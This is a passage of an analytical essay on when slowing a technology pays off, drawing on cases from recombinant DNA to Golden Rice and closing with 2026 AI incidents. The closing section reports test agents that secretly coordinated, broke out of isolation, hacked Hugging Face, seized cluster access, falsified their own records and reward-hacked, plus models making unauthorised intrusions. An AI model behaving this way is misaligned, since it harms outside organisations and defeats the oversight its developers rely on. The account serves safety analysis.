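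Aaron Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995). He and his students examined well-known health and environmental scares, and he judged most of the claims false, exaggerated or unproven. Much of the difference comes from how each side treated doubtful cases. Wildavsky asked whether the danger had been shown to be real, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether it had been ruled out. Weak evidence does neither, so each side can count the same case in its favour. A fair estimate of how often warnings prove right would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, and nobody seems to have made one.

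False alarms can do serious harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine gave about one in every 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The warning was reasonable, since a soldier had died of a new strain of flu, but officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading.

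### When a warning fails

Scott Alexander argues that people make too much of early warnings that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor gives a patient slowly increasing doses of an experimental drug and worries each time that the dose may be too high. Even if the first few doses do no harm, the next one may not be safe, because nearly every drug is poisonous at some dose. Likewise, people who worried about earlier, weaker AI systems may have been wrong about those systems but right about a later one.

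Critics object that this makes warnings impossible to refute. If no harmless dose counts as evidence against the doctor's warning, the doctor can keep repeating it. The same objection applies to Jonas's defence of alarmists, which is that a prophecy of doom may fail because people heeded it and averted the disaster.

Each side is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being safe at all ten levels of capability and a 50% chance of becoming disastrous at one of them, with each level equally likely.

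| Levels passed without harm | Chance that danger still lies ahead | Chance that the next level is disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | — |

The critics are right that each harmless level is evidence that the technology is safe, and the chance that danger lies ahead falls from 50% to 9.1%. But the next step becomes more dangerous, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer levels. So Alexander is right that a run of false alarms doesn't make the next step safer in a case like this. If the danger were more likely to appear at the early levels, the next step could become safer.

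The calculation works only because the levels stop at ten. Someone who says "it will be dangerous eventually" sets no such limit, so they never have to admit a mistake. Doctors can expect a drug to be harmful at some dose because they have seen thousands of other drugs, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. People who warn about AI could answer the critics by saying in advance which systems they expect to be dangerous, and how much progress without harm would change their minds.

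### When a reassurance fails

Reassurances can also be wrong, even when scientists have calculated carefully. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would play almost no part in the reaction. But the bomb's fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fuelled a much larger explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

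Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use Castle Bravo in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) to make a general point about very small risks. When scientists calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance *if their argument is sound*. The argument may contain a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full chance is therefore the sum of two terms:

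P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and the chance of disaster would then be one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Checking the calculation to more decimal places wouldn't help, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

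Sandberg explains on his blog that the problem arose in work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the earth. The remedy is to find several independent arguments for safety. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. One argument that accelerators are safe is that cosmic rays have caused collisions of comparable or greater energy for billions of years without destroying the earth.

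In the post *Don't Worry*, Sandberg describes a 1940 magazine article that told readers not to fear nuclear chain reactions because a French experiment had shown that they died out. They died out in that experiment because the neutrons moved too fast to split many atoms. Engineers later built reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and bombs by using materials that fast neutrons could split. Evidence that something is safe under present conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions. Sandberg compares the article's argument with claims that AI will stay safe because today's systems make too many mistakes.

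The formula changes low estimates proportionally more than high ones. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% admits a 10% chance that the worried group's figure of 20% is right. The sceptic's estimate should rise to about 2.1%, more than 17 times higher. If a worried person makes the same concession to the sceptics, their estimate falls only from 20% to 18%. Conceding that the other side may be right therefore tends to worry confident optimists more than it reassures confident pessimists, at least when the pessimists' estimates are well below 100%.

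This reasoning can also go too far. Someone has to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and that number can't be calculated. Sandberg gives the example of a fear that somebody will summon an army of demons. If an unbeliever gives just 1% weight to the views of people who believe in demons, the risk seems large enough to investigate, and then there is another strange fear to look into. People need to judge beforehand which dangers are worth investigating, as Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle also implied. The formula is most useful when the disaster already has a plausible cause, as it did with a hydrogen bomb.

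### What is easier and harder to foresee

People seem to be fairly good at extending short-run trends, at least in fields where something measurable improves steadily. They can also often identify a hazard early, especially if it resembles one they already know. The experts who warned about leaded petrol in 1925 knew that lead was poisonous and that cars would release it, so they didn't need a theory of how cars would change society.

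Dates are harder to predict. Most of the long-range forecasts that Mullins checked missed even a generous window, and both groups in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal later than it did. This matters for a fixed-length pause, because a two-year pause that begins five years too early may end before the dangerous systems exist. A rule that takes effect when a system passes a particular test doesn't depend on predicting a date, although somebody still has to choose the right test.

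The social effects of technologies are even harder to predict. *Futurism's Track Record* says that futurists, like everyone else, have shown little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Forecasts about the economy were also the least accurate in Mullins's study. Slowing AI because it might damage politics or cause mass unemployment therefore relies on a much weaker kind of forecast than testing whether a system can help someone make a weapon.

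Remedies can surprise people as much as the original technology did. Oil companies added the chemical MTBE to petrol, partly to replace lead, but it leaked from storage tanks and spoiled drinking water. The European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings" includes the case. People had correctly identified lead as a hazard, but they couldn't tell from this whether the substitute would be safe.

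Judging whether to slow a technology requires *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen with a policy and without it. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. If governments pause AI for two years and no catastrophe follows, nobody can check whether one would have happened without the pause. The closest thing to a test is to compare countries that slowed a technology with countries that didn't.

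## What slowing other technologies bought and cost

Countries that slow a technology usually differ in other ways from countries that don't, so comparisons between them are rough. The histories are still useful, because they record what people feared, what they found out during the delay and who was harmed by it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had made such organisms before or could say how likely this was, so Berg postponed the experiment.

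By 1973 biologists had an easy method for combining DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The request covered almost nothing else in biology, and scientists seem to have complied.

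The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with containment matched to the estimated risk. Biologists could do the safest experiments in ordinary laboratories but would need sealed rooms and filtered air for riskier ones. They would use bacteria too weak to survive outdoors and keep postponing the few experiments that seemed most dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

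A team at the NIH then tested the fear in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, and injections infected mice far less readily than the virus itself does. Specialists in gut bacteria also concluded that the weakened laboratory strain could not plausibly start an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

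The rules did cause some delay. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a military laboratory in England that had the required containment, and the attempt failed. But the company Genentech succeeded that year with DNA it had built chemically, which the rules treated more leniently. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay probably did little harm to their health.

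James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it because the danger turned out to be slight. The pause may have averted nothing. It was still a reasonable precaution given what people knew in 1974, since it was short, delayed little research, and covered only the experiments that worried them. A ban on all work with recombinant DNA would have prevented the polyoma experiment, which did a lot to show that the rules could be relaxed.

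### Closing Germany's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors and set a timetable for closing the rest. The last three closed in 2023. Germans feared a severe accident and had no permanent store for the waste. These dangers were much better known than those of recombinant DNA, because reactors had been running around the world for more than fifty years.

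Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the effects of the reactor closures up to 2017. They used hourly records from power plants and machine learning to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They compared these predictions with what happened and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by the extra air pollution.

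An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues (2019) put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Together these numbers imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Halving that value would cut the total by about a third.

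The fall between the two versions shows how sensitive such estimates are, but even the lowest cost is hard to justify by the accidents the phase-out might have prevented. Japan's government expected Fukushima to cost roughly €200 billion. By 2011, five power reactors had suffered major meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. At that rate, and at €200 billion per accident, closing ten reactors avoids an expected loss of about €0.7 billion a year, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

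But the estimate has weaknesses. No one can observe how the German electricity system would have developed with its reactors open. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to close them gradually, and had extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima. If the closures led to more investment in wind and solar power, some of the cost was temporary. An average also leaves out what people might pay to avoid a small chance of having to abandon a city.

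Germany was giving up a mature technology, not delaying a new one, so its case is little help in judging how fast people should have built reactors in the 1950s. But it does show that the effects of giving up a technology depend heavily on what replaces it. Germany could have avoided most of these deaths by closing its coal plants first and its reactors later.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains two added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Opponents feared that the rice would harm health or the environment, and saw it as a way for companies to win acceptance for other genetically modified crops.

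Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what ten years without the rice had cost India:

1. Vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million *disability-adjusted life years* annually. One of these is a year of life lost to early death, or an equivalent amount of illness or disability.
2. On a pessimistic forecast of its effects, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9% of the total.
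3. Breeders had expected the first varieties to be ready in 2002, so by 2012 India had lost about 2 million.
4. Counting later years for slightly less, at a discount rate of 3%, brings the loss down to 1.4 million.

Wesseler and Zilberman also asked whether option value could justify the wait. They assumed a 50% chance that the fears about the rice were unfounded, and that it would take ten years on average to find out. On those assumptions, waiting was worth about $1.1 billion to India, while introducing the rice at once was worth about $2.8 billion minus whatever harm the government feared. So waiting made sense only if the feared harm exceeded $1.7 billion.

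This calculation subtracts the feared harm in full, even though the fears are only 50% likely to be right. Weighting the harm by its probability would raise the threshold to $3.4 billion and strengthen the case against waiting. It also values a year of healthy life at only $500.

Arrow and Fisher's option-value argument usually favours holding back, because development can be postponed but not undone. But holding back Golden Rice also had effects that later approval couldn't undo, since about three-quarters of the health benefits in the estimate came from preventing early deaths and permanent damage to sight.

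The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that the rice was nearly ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call that claim "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). In earlier work, they found that the rice had done poorly in Philippine test plots, and they found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). They also interviewed or surveyed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers, and think that economists have made mistaken assumptions about farmers' willingness to plant it.

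In reply, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, argued that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, and the high cost of approval led breeders to work on insertions one by one instead of testing several in parallel. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation played no part, but it doesn't establish when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. If it would have been ready in 2009 instead of 2002, the loss by 2012 falls to about 600,000 life years before discounting, and to less if farmers had adopted it slowly. Breeders also used the time to raise the grain's beta-carotene content, so children would have gained less from the earliest version.

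Critics also said there are other remedies for vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives were available everywhere. They chose India because they expected the deficiency to last longer there than in countries such as the Philippines, where it had already fallen.

Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. The court cited "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" and prohibited commercial planting until government agencies submit proof of safety, according to the Daily Tribune's *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024). This is close to the strong precautionary principle, because the court banned planting on the grounds of uncertainty and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to grow the rice.

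The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ban was still in force in December 2025 while the court reviewed it. Even government projects to support the crop had stopped, so nobody was finding out whether farmers would grow it or families would eat it.

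Philippine farmers grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes such crops, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that regulators also approved a different modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, wants that approval suspended. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), it argues that poor nutrition comes from poverty and that the country needs social remedies, not "techno-fixes". More evidence about the rice's safety would not address that objection.

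### Drugs that arrived too early or too late

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in around 10,000 babies, many of whom died. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety until the drug's effects became known in late 1961.

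Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide worked because other countries had allowed its sale. She was at first worried about nerve damage, and doctors in Germany and Australia were the ones who noticed the birth defects. If every country had waited without doing further tests, none of them would have learned about the defects. Proper tests on pregnant animals might have revealed the danger without harming any people, but drug companies did not routinely do them.

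In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs were effective, in addition to proof that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the law, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Others pointed out that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

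The pharmacologist William Wardell found a "drug lag" in the United States, where many useful medicines reached patients years later than in Britain. American regulators approved the beta-blocker propranolol for high blood pressure only in 1976, several years after British doctors had started using it. But Britain also approved practolol, a beta-blocker that the United States never approved, and it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens before its maker withdrew it.

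The best evidence on whether slowing drug review does more good than harm comes from a change that sped it up. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened approval times. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life years. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 life years, even if faster review was to blame for all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. Patients therefore gained overall from faster review, at least compared with the pace before 1992. The FDA still required trials, though, so this evidence supports shortening the wait for a decision but not skipping trials.

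### Stopping mirror life before it exists

Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these molecules, and some are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. *Mirror life* would be a whole organism made of such mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made one.

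In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria partly by recognising the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have weak defences against mirror bacteria.
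- The viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat them, would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria.
- Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, or make their own food by photosynthesis.
- They might therefore spread through many ecosystems, and nobody would be able to recall them.

The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such attempts. They did not ask for restrictions on mirror-image drugs.

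The case for stopping work on mirror bacteria is unusually strong because little depends on going ahead. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without mirror organisms. The case comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for maximin, since the worst outcome is catastrophic and people would give up little to avoid it. It also avoids the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, because no industry or customers depend on mirror bacteria yet.

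A contained trial can be the best policy for other technologies, but it is much less attractive for a mirror organism, because a single escape might cause the full harm. Researchers can still learn a lot without building the organism. Immunologists can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, and ecologists can check whether ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness.

Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that building a mirror organism is much further off than the warning suggests and that alarm about it could hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Other sceptics doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough to eat, since the food around them would have the wrong handedness. These objections are mostly about when mirror organisms could be built and which research to restrict. If mirror organisms are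 many decades away, an agreement not to build them sacrifices even less, provided it doesn't also restrict work on mirror molecules.

That line is hard to draw because a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, scientists debated whether to restrict such steps. Earlier that year, many participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary had signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows it to be safe. UNESCO's bioethics advisers also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding, so restraint depends mainly on funders and on the few laboratories with the skills to attempt one.

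### How often restraint has worked

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many apparent counterexamples to the common claim that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a strategic or commercial advantage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and treaties ended the use of weather control in war. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

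Maas collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Several had causes other than caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Other projects ended because they were expensive or because officials were fighting each other. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to people preferring petrol cars because they seemed more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

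The relevant precedents for slowing a dangerous technology are cases in which people could have built it, wanted its benefits and held back because of the danger. Maas finds a few in which concern about risk, treaties or public pressure seems to have mattered. These cases are enough to refute the claim that restraint never works, but they can't show how often it works, because nobody has a matching list of failed attempts.

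Whether a restriction succeeded also depends on its aim. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons don't have them, but nine do. That is a good result if the aim was to limit the number of nuclear powers, but a failure if it was to keep the weapons from existing. A treaty can also seem to be working when it isn't. After signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

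Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even though the people who abandoned it thought it would. This is a fair reason to be less pessimistic about restraint, but it is easy to overstate, because some abandoned technologies were bad ideas that engineers would have dropped even without safety concerns.

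According to Maas, restraint seems easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way, when a single institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. Mirror bacteria meet the first condition fairly well. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which makes restraint harder but not impossible.

### Deaths and disasters that nobody sees

Newspapers around the world published photographs of children harmed by thalidomide. Researchers can estimate how many patients died because a heart drug arrived late, or how many Germans died because coal replaced nuclear power, but they can't identify who those people were. Officials can expect blame for approving a dangerous product but usually not for delaying a useful one, so regulators have a reason to be slower than the public interest requires.

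Advocates of a technology can also exaggerate the harm of delay. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a 2018 review of writing about Golden Rice, describes 17 articles that cited preventable deaths to argue for the rice and mentioned no concerns about it. One called the delay a "silent holocaust". Estimates of lives lost to delay usually assume that the product would have been ready, that people would have used it and that it would have worked. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate includes deaths that the delay did not cause.

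Disasters that precautions prevented are just as hard to count. Thalidomide is an exception, because other countries sold the drug while the United States withheld approval, and the birth defects there showed what could have happened on a similar scale in America. Researchers had no such comparison for recombinant DNA, and the best evidence about what the pause had prevented came from experiments on mice.

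Having survived so far is weak evidence that past risks of extinction were small, because only survivors can look back. Suppose a hundred civilisations each take a gamble with a 30% chance of destroying them. About 70 will survive, and the historians of all 70 will report that the gamble did no harm. Humanity's own record would likewise contain no human extinction, however reckless people had been. The record is still informative about smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. A danger that could kill everyone will often cause lesser accidents first, but not always, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety the closer the feared disaster would come to killing everyone.

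### Narrow pauses and general delay

The cases differ in how much people slowed and in what could end the restriction.

| Case | What people restricted | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Agreement on safe methods |
| Mirror life | Creating mirror organisms | Strong evidence of safety |
| New medicines | Sale of each drug | Results of trials |
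| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Commercial planting | Proof that satisfies the courts |
| German nuclear power | All reactors | Nothing |

The two narrowest restrictions, on recombinant DNA and mirror life, seem to have done the least damage. Biologists who put off a few experiments in 1974 could continue their other work, and chemists can still make mirror drugs. Restrictions on Golden Rice and German reactors did more damage because they stopped products that people needed, and the alternatives were worse or didn't reach everyone.

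A restriction is also more useful when it leaves people free to investigate the danger. Drug companies must run trials to get approval, and biologists tested the risks of recombinant DNA in contained laboratories. By contrast, Germans learned little about how to run reactors safely from closing them.

Research doesn't always end a delay, however. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, one of the closest cases on record to a general slowdown. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. European farmers still grow very few genetically modified crops, because the opposition was never only about safety. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore say beforehand who will judge the results and what will happen if they are good.

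These cases don't show that narrow pauses are always better, because a narrow pause is possible only when people can identify the dangerous step, as Berg and the mirror-life scientists could. The argument for slowing everything is partly about dangers that nobody can identify yet, and none of these cases tests it well. A general delay might give courts, schools and employers time to adapt to a technology whose effects are spread thinly across society. It would also hold up harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and nobody would know what result they were waiting for.

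The scientists who called the 1974 pause also wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong reason to find out quickly whether the danger was real and to lift the restrictions once it seemed not to be. The same interest could have led them to lift the restrictions too soon, and outsiders had little say at Asilomar. People who oppose a technology for reasons other than safety have the opposite incentive, because they would prefer a permanent pause.

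## What AI systems in use have taught

Like the biologists at Asilomar, AI developers mostly test their own work for danger, and they want the work to continue. In 2026 they lost control of several of these tests. The incidents bear on whether small failures will come before large ones and whether people will find AI's dangers by waiting, by contained testing or by wide use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

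In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as *agents*, which carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than it does for its public products, but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

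The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

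The agents were looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test. Most already had the flag through a shortcut, but they assumed the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

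According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company's largest loss was probably the time it lost afterwards, when it paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

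METR had foreseen this general kind of event. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. But nobody seems to have predicted the form it took. Agents with separate tasks divided up the work, and some ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others. OpenAI thinks the messages began because it had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and the behaviour carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

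### Earlier and smaller failures

Small failures did come first. About ten years earlier, researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies clearly went against their developers' or users' intentions.

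OpenAI had more direct warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed. The repair happened to erase the messages, but those in charge of it didn't know the message board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

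Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, missed a warning for longer. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, but nobody found it until August, when staff were collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, largely from its own tests and training, and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring about its tests but provides little evidence about what happens when customers use the models.

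In another incident, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

All these cases came from tests, and none from waiting or from ordinary use by customers. So far, the record favours testing as a way of finding such dangers. But the tests were less contained than the people running them thought. Hacking tests pose a containment problem that laboratory drug tests don't, because the better a system does on the test, the less likely the barriers around it are to hold.

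In the two-period model described earlier, a trial was worth running only if the chance that it would miss the danger or set off the full harm was below about 39%. That chance was fixed in the model, but it may rise as AI systems improve. A trial that was worth running on one system could therefore be too dangerous to run on its successor under the same conditions.

### Whether the next warning will be as cheap

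OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On this reading, people learned that agents can escape from a test while the damage was modest and before anyone had built a system that could do much worse. The company now requires automatic monitoring of its agents' written reasoning when capable models can use software tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This resembles the trial, error and correction that Wildavsky described.

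The monitoring already existed in July, but OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests. The company later ran its current monitors over the records and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls in customers' versions. If these results are right, better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most of the damage.

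The more worrying reading is that such a warning requires a system that can cause trouble but is bad at hiding it. The agents in July planned the attack openly in their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had managed it in places. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, and the falsified entries were small tests. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed better disguised falsifications. A more capable system might leave no evidence that investigators could recognise.

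The agents had also stopped attacking Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed them. Their last significant attack there was on 13 July, around the time Hugging Face cut off their access. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its employees first saw the messages.

The better reading depends on how long AI systems stay at the stage where they can break out but can't cover it up. Suppose this stage would last two years at the old rate of progress. A company that takes two months to act on a warning could learn from several warnings in that time. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last one year and the company could learn from about half as many. Slowing down helps because it gives people more time to respond to each failure, but a company could gain as much by responding faster.

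Neither of the main accounts can settle the matter. The scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly because there was too much material to read without AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

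OpenAI gives more detail about the damage and is frank about the signs it missed. But it has an interest in presenting the problem as one it can fix, and METR's investigation did not check its claims about the monitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a separate exercise by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had in place for its internal agents on 21 July. These weaknesses are a reason to doubt that monitoring would have worked as well against agents trying to avoid it.

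### Repairing flaws as fast as AI finds them

In July, the agents broke in partly through previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in software that OpenAI used. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. Resilience will then depend partly on how quickly defenders can repair their software.

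Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, so a rise in the number of known flaws isn't bad news in itself. To take invented numbers, if people recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 2% of them in both years, the number exploited would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. But many of the newly recorded flaws might have been in the software for years, and nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about.

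If AI makes software flaws easy to find, defenders may run short of labour, because someone still has to write each repair, check that it breaks nothing and get users to install it. A short delay before everyone can use a new flaw-finding system would help if software maintainers used the time to work through a backlog of repairs. Without more people or better repair tools, a delay would mostly postpone the problem.

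### Trials of everyday uses

Escape is much less of a worry with everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring. There are reasonable arguments that an AI tutor will give every student patient individual help, and that students will let it do their thinking. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which effect is larger, or whether students will bother to use the tutor at all.

A school can test an AI tutor at low risk by giving it to some randomly chosen classes and comparing their results with the other classes' results. If the tutor does harm, the school can withdraw it. A one-term trial would still miss the slower effects that concern Gans, and a good result in one school might not hold in another where teachers use the tutor differently.

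### What outside reviewers can see

A school can run such a trial itself, but evidence about the most capable AI systems is harder to get because companies hold most of it and decide who can see it.

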